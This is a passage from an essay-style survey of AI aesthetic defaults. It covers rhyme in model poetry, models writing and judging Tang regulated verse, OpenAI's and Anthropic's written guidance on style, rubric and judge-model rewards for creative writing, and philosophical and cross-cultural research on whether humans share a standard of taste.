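One possible cause is that models are trained on more rhymed poems than unrhymed ones. Heuser checked which historical poems appeared in an open training collection, and which ones closed models could reproduce. The poems identified in these ways did not rhyme noticeably more than the others. But this test covered only published literary verse. Rettberg (2026), in *Do LLMs normalise or idealise*, reports the fan fiction scholar Marianne Gunderson's objection that the web holds a great deal of amateur poetry, which may rhyme far more often.

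A comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1 suggests that training text only partly explains why models rhyme. Both versions had learned from the same text, but only one had gone through instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. Heuser gave each the first five lines of historical poems to continue. With poems by postwar poets, the tuned version rhymed about 60% of the time and the untuned one about 10%. If amateur verse on the web fully explained the rhyming, the untuned version should have rhymed much more. However, it may have followed the style of the five lines, and might rhyme more often if given only the word "poem".

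Chen, Gröner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Diversity in Automatic Poetry Generation*, trained models directly on English and German quatrains and found that they often rhymed too little. A language model's tendency to rhyme evidently depends on its training.

Rettberg suggests that instruction tuning passes on the judgements of hurried, underpaid people who aren't expert readers of poetry. The preference formula from the first section shows how little such raters would need to favour rhyme. Going from 10% to 60% multiplies the odds of a rhymed poem by 13.5, because the odds rise from 1/9 to 3/2. The formula multiplies the odds by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward between a rhymed and an unrhymed poem, so

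gap = β × ln(13.5) ≈ 2.6β

At β = 0.1, the gap is 0.26, which corresponds to raters choosing the rhymed poem 56% of the time. This is only an illustration, since Llama's training was more complicated. Instruction tuning also uses example answers, which may include rhymed poems. A developer could separate the effect of the examples from that of the preferences by measuring rhyme after training on the examples and again after training on preferences.

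### Readers who preferred ChatGPT to famous poets

Lay readers can prefer this kind of verse. For *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, Porter and Machery (2024) collected five poems by each of ten English-language poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky (born 1978). They also asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five per poet.

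In the first experiment, 1,634 people in the United States each read five real poems by one poet and five imitations, and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

In the second, 696 people rated five human poems and five AI poems on 14 qualities, using seven-point scales. About a third were told that all the poems were by human poets, another third that all were by AI, and the rest were told nothing about the authors. The AI poems scored about one point higher for overall quality, and every AI poem scored higher than every human one. The gap was largest for rhythm, at 1.17 points. Only originality showed no clear difference.

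Readers who thought poems were written by AI scored them about 0.8 points lower than readers who thought they were written by humans. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a reanalysis, notes that the "human" label also named a known poet. Some of the difference may therefore reflect the poet's fame rather than a dislike of AI.

Porter and Machery think readers preferred the AI poems because they were easier to understand. When people in the first experiment explained their guesses, they complained 144 times that a human poem didn't make sense, compared with 29 times for an AI poem. Readers also seem to have expected to like human poems more, and so took enjoying a poem as a sign that a human wrote it. 90% of them read poetry a few times a year or less.

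In the full set of 100, the AI poems were also much more likely to rhyme throughout (89%, compared with 40% of the human ones). The experiments therefore can't show whether readers preferred plain meaning or regular sound. Researchers could test this by giving readers difficult poems that rhyme and simple ones that don't.

Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, accepts the explanation but rejects the word "indistinguishable". One of the 50 AI poems only quoted the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. The other 49 were 42 poems in quatrains, five Shakespearean sonnets and two single couplets. Even the imitations of Whitman all rhymed, although he is famous for long unrhymed lines. The participants missed these patterns, but Davis found that a simple rule based on stanza and rhyme scheme could tell AI poems from human ones about 88% of the time.

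Davis also suggests that readers might have preferred human poets with more popular appeal, such as Longfellow, Kipling or Frost. This seriously limits the second experiment, which used only five human poems, including T. S. Eliot's satire of a newspaper that no longer exists.

Trained readers may well choose differently, as they do with prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred human passages to those AI models produced from prompts alone, while general readers rated the AI's writing quality higher. If developers collect votes from people like the participants in these experiments, the votes will probably reinforce the models' use of rhymed quatrains.

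### The rules of Tang regulated verse

Chinese poets settled the rules of regulated verse under the Tang dynasty (618–907). A poem has eight lines of equal length, either five or seven characters, and each character is one syllable. The even-numbered lines share one rhyme, which the first line may also use.

Every character counts as either level or oblique, depending on its tone. In a five-character line, one of the second and fourth characters must be level and the other oblique. The second line of each couplet reverses the pattern of the first, and the first line of the next couplet repeats that reversed pattern. The two middle couplets must be parallel, with each word in one line matched by a word of the same kind in the other.

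The first four lines of Du Fu's "Spring View", from 757, show these rules at work:

| Modern pronunciation | Word for word | Tones in Tang Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| guó pò shān hé zài | state broken, hills rivers remain | oblique, **oblique**, level, **level**, oblique |
| chéng chūn cǎo mù shēn | city spring, grass trees deep | level, **level**, oblique, **oblique**, level |
| gǎn shí huā jiàn lèi | moved-by times, flowers splash tears | oblique, **level**, level, **oblique**, oblique |
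| hèn bié niǎo jīng xīn | hating parting, birds startle heart | oblique, **oblique**, oblique, **level**, level |

*Shēn* rhymes with *xīn*. The last two lines here are the first of the parallel couplets, so "flowers" matches "birds" and "tears" matches "heart".

Randomly chosen characters would almost never produce such a pattern. In an eight-line poem with five characters per line, 16 characters have to fit it, and only two arrangements of their tones are allowed. If level and oblique tones were equally common, random characters would fit the pattern once in 2¹⁶/2 = 32,768 attempts.

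Chinese pronunciation has also changed since the Tang. *Guó* and *bié* now have a tone that counts as level, but both were oblique for Du Fu. A model that relies on modern Mandarin will therefore misclassify some characters that a historical rhyme table lists correctly.

Tang poets also wrote quatrains with five or seven characters per line. Regulated quatrains follow the same tonal rules but don't need parallel couplets.

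### Six models as Tang poets and judges

In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models* (2025), Ma, Yao and Haensch had six small open models write 15,000 poems in the Tang style. The models were versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM, Mistral, Baichuan and Gemma. Each prompt named a form, a poet to imitate, a theme, an emotion and an image. For example, a prompt could call for a sad seven-character quatrain about parting, with willows, in the style of Du Fu.

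All six models then scored all the poems from 1 to 5 on sound and metre, theme, emotion, imagery and structure, and language. The poems by Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek received the highest scores, which were similar across the three. Two scholars of classical Chinese poetry then judged 50 poems from each of these three models, without knowing which model had written them.

The scholars disagreed sharply with the models. They gave Qwen an average of 4.53, Gemma 3.76 and DeepSeek 3.72. For sound and metre, Qwen scored 4.46 and Gemma 1.72.

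Gemma kept writing seven-character quatrains even when the prompt asked for another form, such as five-character regulated verse. It also put English words into Chinese poems, and one of its quatrains ends the second line with "blown", where the rhyme should fall. DeepSeek mostly kept to the correct line and poem lengths, but it sometimes combined famous lines by different poets. Once, when asked for a poem about homesickness, it wrote a commentary on Li Bai's famous one instead.

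Gemma was built by Google, an American company, yet it defaulted to a Chinese form when prompted in Chinese. The English default may therefore come largely from the language of the request rather than from a general Western bias. Both defaults happen to have four lines, though the rules within those lines are different.

The model judges knew which form the prompt had requested, but they failed to penalise faults that should have been easy to spot, such as four lines in place of eight. Ma and colleagues call this an "echo chamber", because models that learned from similar text had the same blind spot. Averaging several judges' scores doesn't remove an error they all make.

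The correlations are weaker evidence for this than Ma and colleagues suggest. Across all 150 poems, the scholars' and model judges' scores for sound and metre had a correlation of 0.20. For Gemma's poems alone it was −0.18, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The scholars also gave most of Gemma's poems low marks, which left little variation for the judges' scores to match. The stronger evidence is that the judges scored Gemma almost level with Qwen, although the scholars found that Gemma often broke the rules.

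The scholars' scores have limits too. One scholar co-wrote the study, the other was a collaborator, and each poem was scored by only one of them. The prompts also named the forms without stating their rules. A model might do better if given the tonal pattern, as the Lyria music generator did when given the notes of a maqam.

Some of the tradition's standards concern what images mean and can't be reduced to a pattern of tones. Willows stand for parting in Chinese poetry, partly because the word sounds like the word for "stay". Ma and colleagues found that all six models linked the moon with tranquillity and wild geese with sadness, but none linked willows with sadness. They measured these links with an embedding model and warn that embedding models learn mainly from prose, so the measure may have missed the willow association. A scholar could settle whether it did by reading the willow poems.

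Larger models have since written classical Chinese verse. *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026) contains 20,388 poems by DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, Kimi-K2 and Doubao Seed-1.6, including some revised after a critique. It tests whether readers and software can detect AI poems. The same poems could be used to check whether these models follow the tonal rules, and a program with a Tang rhyme table could do most of that checking.

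### Haiku, ghazals and Greek rhyme

A traditional Japanese haiku has three parts of five, seven and five sound units, a word that signals the season, and a "cutting word" that divides the poem. The sound units are shorter than English syllables, so "Tōkyō" counts as four. English haiku usually apply the same counts to syllables, which changes the form.

Glaser reports that models can now reliably write English haiku in the 5-7-5 pattern, but not an invented version with 6, 8 and 6 syllables. Since the invented form is no harder for someone who can count syllables, the models have probably learned the sound of a familiar pattern without learning to count syllables in general. That would also make them worse at rarer forms.

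The ghazal has a more complicated rhyme scheme. Each couplet ends with the same word or phrase, and the rhyme comes just before it. If the first two lines end with "stone in the rain" and "alone in the rain", the next couplet might end with "unknown in the rain". In Persian and Urdu, all the lines must also share a metre, and each couplet should make sense by itself.

Walsh and colleagues included the ghazal among their 24 forms, but their general rhyme count covered only the ends of lines. In a ghazal, the repeated phrase comes at the end and the rhyme comes before it, so the count can't show whether the rhyme is right. A proper test would cover the phrase, the rhyme and the metre, and then have readers of ghazals judge whether each couplet stands on its own.

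*LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) set a stricter test in Modern Greek, asking models to write four-line poems with particular kinds of rhyme. One kind matches the last three syllables, as "beautiful" and "dutiful" do in English, and a "rich" rhyme also matches the consonant before the stressed vowel. Without outside checks, models produced valid poems less than 4% of the time. When a program checked the sounds and sent failed attempts back, 19 of the 26 test cases (73.1%) were valid.

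The models could therefore find suitable words but couldn't reliably check whether the words were suitable. They were also poor at identifying types of rhyme. Claude 4.5's best accuracy was 53.8%, achieved when it reasoned step by step and could consult reference material.

Rhyme isn't the easiest option for every model. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), a model given expert feedback learned to write coherent free verse in Hebrew but could not learn the rhyme and metre of classical Hebrew poetry. An American editor who dislikes rhyme might welcome that result, but a reader of medieval Hebrew verse would see a missing skill.

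A program that checks sound can improve a model's form without improving its poetry. A rhyme program can't detect whether the 19 valid Greek poems are dull. Readers can also see merit in a poem that breaks a rule, as with Realuyo's fifteenth line. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people couldn't tell AI haiku from human ones. They rated AI haiku produced with human help the most beautiful, and a program that only counts syllables could not have supplied that help.

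## Written rules and automated judges for creative writing

A program can count the syllables in a haiku, but it can't check a short story against a correct answer. So developers of language models write down part of their standard for good writing and rely on raters or judge models for the rest. The best-known public document of this kind is OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour.

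### OpenAI's guidance on creativity and style in 2025

OpenAI (2025) included a guideline called "Be creative" in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec. According to the guideline, the model should surprise and delight the user, find unexpected connections and take some risks instead of always choosing the safest option. Creativity must not make its responses less truthful, clear or useful. OpenAI (2025) kept the same wording in the October version.

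The guideline gives two examples, neither of them a poem or a story. In one, a user wants a witty name for a podcast about real estate in Las Vegas, and "The House Always Wins" is a good answer while "vegas living" is a bad one. In the other, a bakery needs a tweet about a discount, and the model should offer several versions in different tones. Few people would dispute either verdict, so the examples give little help with harder choices, such as whether a story should explain its ending.

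Under a second guideline, "Be clear and direct", the model should write lucid, succinct and well-organised text and, by default, avoid hyperbole, clichés and "purple prose". This is sensible advice for answering questions, but it is also an aesthetic norm. Writers of Chinese parallel prose and of rhymed prose in Arabic and Persian valued ornament, and a reader of those traditions might find a succinct imitation poor.

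A user who wants ornate prose can ask for it. Guidelines are the weakest kind of rule in the Spec, and the context of a conversation can override them even without an explicit instruction. They mostly affect the default output, although a model trained on them too heavily could resist requests for another style, as some image generators did.

Other parts of the October 2025 version go into much more detail about style. In one example, a user asks how encryption works. OpenAI rejects one answer as too dry and another, which describes the method as an "intricate mathematical dance", as romanticised. It approves an answer that falls between the two. In a similar example about planetary orbits, OpenAI rejects an answer that "overshoots fascination". These examples concern conversation, but a model may carry the same restraint into fiction.

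Both 2025 versions also include a poem by a user:

> 10:30 pm, hotel room, mcrib fries & mcflurry

The haiku in OpenAI's example has three parts of five, three and seven syllables when read aloud. The approved reply praises the poem's specificity, suggests adding a sensory detail and mentions that it doesn't follow the 5-7-5 pattern, which it calls "perfectly fine for a modern haiku". A second reply only praises the poem, and OpenAI marks it as a violation because it leaves out the syllable pattern. Neither reply mentions the season word or the cutting word, which matter at least as much in the Japanese tradition. The example appears under a rule against flattery, so its main purpose is to make feedback honest, but it also teaches the model one idea of what a haiku is.

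Another example asks for an unrhymed poem whose lines all have exactly nine or 13 syllables. The approved reply includes a warning that the user may want to check the count. This is an honest way to handle the fact that the model may be unable to count syllables reliably, but it doesn't improve the model's counting.

When a user requests a Valentine's card, OpenAI instead wants the model to ask first whether the card should be romantic or funny, and whether the couple share any special memories. OpenAI counts writing a card immediately as a violation because the result would be generic. Asking lets the user set the standard before the model applies its default. It would work equally well for "a poem", which could mean a ghazal, a sonnet or free verse, but users who want something quickly might find the question annoying.

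The 2025 versions address culture elsewhere, in examples about not stereotyping users. If a user in traditional clothing asks for dinner recipes, the model should ask which cuisines they like instead of guessing from their clothes. In the February version, a model asked to continue in a Nepalese accent should change only its accent, without adding a remark about brave sherpas. But the guidelines on creativity and clarity don't mention that literary traditions have different standards, so the model or its raters have to decide when a different standard applies.

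### The revision of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to judge well in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company dropped most of the detailed style guidance and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer.

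This could help people whose taste differs from OpenAI's. A user who likes long, ornate sentences now has fewer written defaults to override. But a first-time user who types "write me a story" reveals almost nothing about their taste, so the model will probably fall back on habits learned from training data and raters. A preference that exists only in a model's parameters is also harder for outsiders to examine and criticise than a written rule against purple prose.

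The new Spec gives more guidance on users whose preferences the model knows something about. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. It should also distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. If someone once asked for a limerick for a birthday party, the model shouldn't keep writing them limericks. If that person later asks for an unrhymed elegy, the model shouldn't rhyme it, whatever it has inferred about their taste.

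In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a comparison of the old and new versions, the blogger Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI removed sections called "Love humanity" and "Be curious". Mowshowitz objects to the label "style guidance" for these sections, arguing that they were values rather than matters of style. The distinction also matters for fiction, because a writer's curiosity about people affects which characters and details appear in a story, whereas a rule about clichés mostly affects the sentences.

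Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. The older podcast and bakery examples have the same weakness.

The revision may not have changed much in practice yet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models don't fully reflect the Spec. Researchers could measure the revision's effect by giving models from before and after it the same bare requests for stories and poems, then comparing the range of styles.

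### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have in a document it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's guidance for Claude lists creative expression among the values to weigh when a request might cause harm. For example, a novelist may need a realistic account of a crime, but someone else could use a story as cover for getting dangerous information. The guidance helps determine what Claude may write about, but it doesn't define a good story or poem.

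A passage on pluralism is more relevant to taste. Anthropic wants Claude to be a presence that people across many traditions, religions and worldviews would have reason to welcome, and to be wary of "homogenizing or flattening the world's diversity". The passage is about ways of life and value systems in general, not literary forms, but applied to writing, it would give Claude a reason not to turn every poem into rhymed quatrains. It doesn't specify how much variety is enough, or whether Claude should vary its defaults or only respond well when a user names a tradition.

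### Turning a standard into a reward

In mathematics, a program can often check a model's answers and reward the correct ones. For creative writing, developers need another source of reward. They can train a reward model on readers' choices, as with images, or give a judge model a rubric (a written list of criteria).

A rubric usually produces a weighted average. If a text scores sₖ on criterion k, and that criterion has weight wₖ, then

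score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The weights can decide which kind of poem wins. Suppose that a judge gives two poems these invented scores out of ten:

| | Clarity | Imagery | Originality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain poem | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Difficult poem | 4 | 9 | 9 |

If clarity counts for 40% of the score and the other two qualities for 30% each, the difficult poem wins 7.0 to 6.9. If clarity counts for 50% and the others for 25% each, the plain poem wins 7.25 to 6.5. The judge scores each quality the same way in both cases, but a generator trained on the second rubric would learn to write plainer poems.

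The Chinese company Moonshot had its language model Kimi K2 judge its own answers on subjective tasks against written criteria such as clarity, fluency and objectivity, according to the model's 2025 technical report. Moonshot warns that these criteria can favour answers that sound confident, even where the subject calls for doubt. The same preference might count against a story with a hesitant or unreliable narrator.

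*Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a method that combines readers' choices with written principles. In the first of two stages, the developers train a judge model on pairs of texts for which people have recorded a preference. For each pair, the judge writes down principles that suit the request, criticises both texts and scores them. It earns a reward when it gives the higher score to the text people chose. The developers can therefore check its scores against a recorded choice, even though the quality of a story has no correct answer.

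The developers then use the judge to train the generator:

1. The generator writes a group of texts for the same prompt.
2. The training program picks one of them at random as a temporary reference.
3. The judge compares each of the other texts with the reference.
4. A text that wins gets a reward of +1, and a text that loses gets −1.
5. Training makes the winning texts more likely and the losing ones less likely.

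The standard rises during training because the reference always comes from the generator's current output. The method also avoids a problem with single scores, which a generator can learn to raise by writing longer texts or adding explanations. *Writing-Zero* reports that the method resists these tricks better than training with an ordinary reward model does.

A reward of +1 or −1 hides how divided readers are. If a judge reliably predicts the majority's choice, a story gets +1 whether 60% or 99% of readers prefer it to the reference. A story that 40% of readers love and the rest dislike gets −1. By contrast, with the Bradley-Terry formula from the first section, a 60–40 split produces a much smaller difference in reward than a 99–1 split.

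Because the judge writes principles for each request, it could be more flexible than a fixed rubric. For a ghazal, one principle could be that each couplet should stand on its own. But the judge is rewarded for matching people's recorded choices. If those people preferred poems with a continuous story, the judge would learn to score such poems higher, whatever principles it wrote. Krea guarded against uniform results in images differently, by adding a separate reward for diversity.

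### Reward models tested on English and Chinese writing

A reward model can do well on an ordinary test by detecting errors or favouring longer answers. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench to remove these clues. It contains 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, from eight genres of creative writing. The two texts in each pair are matched for correctness, factual accuracy and length, and human annotators chose the one they preferred. A model therefore has to predict preferences based on qualities such as creativity, style or emotional effect.

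The paper's abstract gives these results, where guessing would score 50%:

| Type of model | How it judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Standard reward models | Give each text a single score | 52.7% |
| General language models as judges | Follow an instruction to choose, with no special training | 53.9% |
| Generative reward models | Write out their reasoning before choosing | 81.8% |

Standard reward models have been the usual choice for preference training, so their poor accuracy on creative writing is a serious problem. A developer who used one to choose between two equally correct stories would match the annotators' choice barely more often than by chance.

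*Beyond Correctness* suggests that successful models of taste may need to reason before they judge. Reasoning may be only part of the explanation, because general language models can also reason about a text and did little better than guessing. The generative reward models had also been trained to judge. A fairer test would train two copies of one model on the same preferences and let only one write out its reasoning.

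Individual models' accuracy also varied by genre, from 18.2% to 81.8%, and larger models weren't consistently better. A score of 18.2% is much worse than guessing, and a generator trained with that model would learn to write what the annotators disliked. Some of the extremes may be due to chance, though. A model that got two of 11 pairs right would score 18.2%, and one that got nine right would score 81.8%, so both figures could come from a genre with very few pairs.

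The benchmark covers English and Chinese but can't show how the two groups of readers differ in taste. It uses different pairs in each language, so a model may do worse in Chinese because of the language, the selection of texts or the annotators' taste. Researchers could ask bilingual readers from both groups to judge the same pairs. Even then, one preferred answer per pair wouldn't show whether the chosen text was good by the standards of a particular tradition.

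A judge that matches human choices 82% of the time may still share the blind spots of the texts it learned from, as the model judges of Tang verse did. WritingPreferenceBench compares models with annotators in general, so a specialist could disagree with both.

### Similar answers from different models

A user who dislikes one model's taste may find much the same taste in another. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 real requests that have many good answers, such as creative writing and brainstorming. They then compared answers from the same model and from different models.

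In one example, 25 models each responded 50 times to a request for a metaphor about time. Most of the 1,250 answers compared time to either a river or a weaver, and the river was more common. Models from different companies sometimes produced nearly identical phrases.

Jiang and colleagues measured similarity with embeddings, as researchers do for images and music. Answers from two different models typically had a similarity of about 0.7 to 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Some of that similarity is unavoidable, since every answer to the request is a metaphor about time. Human answers to the same requests would be a useful baseline. The repeated rivers and weavers are easier to interpret because the request doesn't require either.

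The reason different models give similar answers is less clear. Companies train their models on much of the same text, some models learn from the output of others, and developers may collect preferences from similar raters. *Artificial Hivemind* shows the similarity but can't establish which of these factors cause it. It tested models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may give more varied answers.

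Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, from 25 people per item. Reward models and judge models matched people's ratings less well when individual preferences differed.

### Indian and American writers with the same assistant

Similar answers may also affect how people write. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports an experiment in which 118 people from India and the United States wrote short English texts on subjects from their culture, such as a favourite food or festival. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences.

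The assistant's suggestions often defaulted to American culture. It suggested pizza as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite holiday. When an Indian participant typed "S" to begin the name of the actor Shah Rukh Khan, it could suggest Shaquille O'Neal or Scarlett Johansson.

When Indian participants used the assistant, their writing became more like the Americans'. Both style and subject matter changed, so someone could write about an Indian dish or festival but describe it in more generic terms. A benchmark that only checks for the right dish would not detect the change in style.

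The assistant saved Americans more time than it saved Indians. Indian participants accepted more of its suggestions but gained less from them because they had to change them more often.

Greater similarity between the two groups doesn't by itself prove that the Indian participants moved towards an American style, because both groups could have moved towards the model's own style. The suggestions of pizza and Christmas support the first explanation, but an experiment with a second assistant trained mainly on Indian writing would test it more directly. If American participants then began to write more like Indians, that would show that the model's default was responsible.

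The experiment also used only one assistant and short texts, most of them closer to personal essays than to fiction or poetry. Suggestions that appear in the middle of a sentence probably influence a writer more than a draft the writer requests and then edits. The experiment didn't follow participants afterwards, so it can't show whether the Indian writers kept the new style when they wrote alone.

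## Whether there is a human standard of taste to align to

Developers often say they train models on human preferences, which implies that people share a single set. Training on a single set makes sense if people broadly agree about what is good, or if some people judge so well that everyone else should defer to them. Philosophers have argued about both ideas since the eighteenth century, and psychologists have more recently measured how much listeners and viewers agree.

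### Hume, Kant and Bourdieu on whose judgement counts

The Scottish philosopher David Hume defended a common standard in his 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste". He accepted that beauty depends on people's feelings, but he denied that all feelings are equally good guides to it. He thought it absurd, for example, to rank the minor poet John Ogilby with John Milton. He defined the standard of taste as the joint verdict of critics who have good sense, delicate feeling, practice, wide experience comparing works and freedom from prejudice.

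Hume explains delicacy with a story adapted from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel, and one notices a hint of leather, the other a hint of iron. People laugh at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap.

A developer who followed Hume would collect ratings from a few practised critics instead of a large crowd. The studies in which 43 researchers ranked Chinese paintings and two scholars judged Tang verse did something similar. Hume also wanted critics to take the position of the audience a work was made for, so a judge of ghazals would first have to learn what ghazal listeners expect.

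It's hard to pick the critics, though, because nothing in a poem can prove them right the way the key in the barrel proved Hume's wine tasters right. Hume relied partly on time, since Homer was admired in Athens and Rome and later in Paris and London, but a newly generated picture hasn't had time to pass that test. Good critics can also disagree. Hume thought that some differences came from temperament, or from the customs of an age or country, and that nobody was at fault for them. For example, a young reader may prefer Ovid and an older one Tacitus. So even Hume's theory doesn't supply one score for every work.

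Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), distinguished the beautiful from the agreeable. Someone who enjoys a Canary wine should say that it is agreeable "to me", but someone who calls a building beautiful claims that everyone ought to agree. No rule can prove that claim, and neither can a vote, because a hundred people's praise for a poem doesn't oblige the next reader to find it beautiful.

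Kant's account affects what a developer should ask raters, though it doesn't favour any group of them. Someone asked "Which do you like?" reports what they find agreeable, while someone asked "Which is beautiful?" makes a claim about how everyone should respond. Midjourney mixes the two when it asks users which picture is more beautiful according to their own personal taste. Kant also thought that a judgement of beauty must be free of personal interest, which rules out Meta's question about whether a clip would be useful for making popular videos. Even with a better question, ratings could predict what people will enjoy but couldn't establish that their judgements are right.

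The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu thought that taste marks social position. For *Distinction* (1979), he drew on surveys of more than 1,200 people in 1960s France, which included a question about which subjects would make a beautiful photograph. Working-class people tended to choose appealing or meaningful subjects, such as a sunset or a first communion. People with more education were more likely to say that cabbages could make a beautiful photograph and to dismiss the sunset as trite. Bourdieu argued that people learn such preferences from their families and schools, and that these preferences set them apart from other classes, usually without anyone intending it.

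On Bourdieu's view, Hume's qualified critics mostly come from an educated class, and a panel of them records that class's taste. Developers should therefore record raters' education, occupation and background, and report results for each group. Chen and colleagues found that education was associated with the largest differences in taste. This fits Bourdieu's view, but it also fits Hume's, since educated people may have had more practice with art. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare people from different classes who have had equal practice.

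Arielli (2024) applies a similar idea to AI in *Made by and for humans?*. Whether people call a picture kitsch depends partly on their class and on whom they want to distance themselves from, so a model that recognised bad taste would need information about whose judgement it was predicting. Arielli also warns that training on average preferences risks producing "artificial kitsch". These points are in tension, because if a sunset is kitsch only to some viewers, a model that generates sunsets fails only those viewers and may please the rest.

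Disagreement alone doesn't refute Hume or Kant, who both expected it. Some recent philosophers go further and argue against objective aesthetic standards on the grounds that disagreement about art is good and that people's taste is part of who they are. *Universalism and the Problem of Aesthetic Diversity* defends objective standards by separating the arguments from diversity, disagreement and the personal side of taste, and replying to each. Under a common standard, for example, a haiku and an opera could be equally good, and people would still be free to love only one of them.

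### Consonance among the Tsimane'

Western listeners hear some combinations of notes as consonant, or pleasant, and others as dissonant. Many scientists assumed that this preference was innate. *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception* (McDermott, Schultz and colleagues, 2016) tested that assumption with the Tsimane', an Indigenous people in the Bolivian Amazon whose own music has no harmony.

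In the first of two studies, 64 Tsimane', 50 people from a Bolivian town and the capital, and 48 people in the United States rated the pleasantness of sounds on a four-point scale. The Americans strongly preferred consonant chords, and the residents of the Bolivian town and capital preferred them less strongly. The Tsimane' rated consonant and dissonant chords as equally pleasant.

McDermott and colleagues checked several other explanations. The Tsimane' preferred laughter to gasps, so they evidently understood the task. Like everyone else, they disliked roughness, the rapid beating produced when two very close pitches reach the same ear. In the second study, they could often hear when part of a tone was mistuned, and even those who were best at this didn't mind dissonance. The researchers also built harmonies from recordings of Tsimane' songs. American listeners preferred the consonant versions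 of this unfamiliar music, while the Tsimane' again had no preference.

*The pleasantness of sensory dissonance is mediated by musical style and expertise* notes that other researchers have challenged how far this result generalises. A preference that varies with exposure may still have some biological basis. *Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians* found that Tsimane' and American listeners were both more likely to mistake two notes for a single sound when the notes were consonant, but only the Americans preferred consonant notes. People can therefore hear the same similarity between notes and differ about whether it is pleasant.

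For *Preferences for consonance are evident in Indigenous Amazonians* (2025), McPherson-McNato, Undurraga and colleagues returned to Tsimane' villages after some had gained electricity and mobile phone coverage. They scored each Tsimane' participant from 0 to 16 on contact with the wider world, using questions about schooling, trade, phones, church attendance and similar matters, and split the participants at the median score.

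| Group | People | Average contact score | Preference for consonant intervals |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Tsimane' villagers with less contact | 52 | 4.2 | None detected |
| Tsimane' villagers with more contact | 55 | 8.1 | Small |
| Tsimane' living in the town of San Borja | 26 | 10.7 | Moderate |
| Other San Borja residents | 42 | Not measured | Moderate |
| Residents of Santa Cruz, Bolivia's largest city | 28 | Not measured | Strong |
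| Non-musicians in Boston | 32 | Not measured | Strong |

The comparison between the two groups of villagers is weaker than the table suggests. Only one group had a statistically significant preference, but the difference between the groups was not significant for intervals (p = 0.31) or chords (p = 0.60). The difference was significant for single tones with harmonic or inharmonic frequencies (p = 0.0003), which isolate one component of consonance. The clearer preference among Tsimane' who live in town also supports the idea that exposure matters, although people who move to town may differ in other ways from those who stay.

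If exposure shapes such preferences, a rating partly reflects what the rater has already heard. A developer who collected ratings in San Borja would find a preference for consonance and could easily mistake it for a universal one.

### Rhythm and song in many societies

*Commonality and variation in mental representations of music* (Jacoby, Polak and colleagues, 2024) studied rhythm in 39 groups of people from 15 countries. A computer played three clicks in a random rhythm that repeated every two seconds, and a participant tapped along. The computer then played the participant's taps as the next rhythm, and so on for five rounds. The participant's errors accumulated over the rounds, shifting the rhythm toward what they expected to hear.

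Every group drifted towards rhythms with simple whole-number ratios. Two appeared in every group, 1:1:1 (three equal gaps) and 1:1:2 (one gap twice as long as the others). Other rhythms depended on local music. The 3:3:2 rhythm was strongest among dancers from a village in Mali, where it was prominent in 46% of the excerpts the researchers recorded. Drummers in Mali also drifted towards 7:2:3, which several recognised as the rhythm of a popular dance called Maraka.

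University students and online participants resembled Americans more than other groups did. Students in Mali showed a much weaker tendency towards 3:3:2 than Malian musicians and dancers, although all three groups spoke nearly the same languages. So a developer who recruits raters online in 15 countries may still get ratings that mostly reflect one musical culture, because a rater's nationality is a poor guide to the music they grew up with.

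The experiment measured what people hear and reproduce, not what they like. Someone can recognise a 3:3:2 rhythm at once and still find it dull.

Research on song has a similar limit. *Universality and diversity in human song* (Mehr, Singh and colleagues, 2019) combined ethnographers' descriptions of singing in 60 societies with recordings of 118 songs from 86 societies. It found music in every society examined. The singing described varied in formality, excitement and religious content, but more within societies than between them. When 29,357 people online heard the recordings and guessed whether each was a dance song, lullaby, healing song or love song, they were right about 42% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

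A song's sound therefore gives strangers some clue to its purpose. A music generator could learn from recordings around the world that lullabies tend to be calm. But a listener who correctly identifies a lullaby may not know whether it's a good one, and the experiment didn't test this.

### Faces, landscapes and works of art

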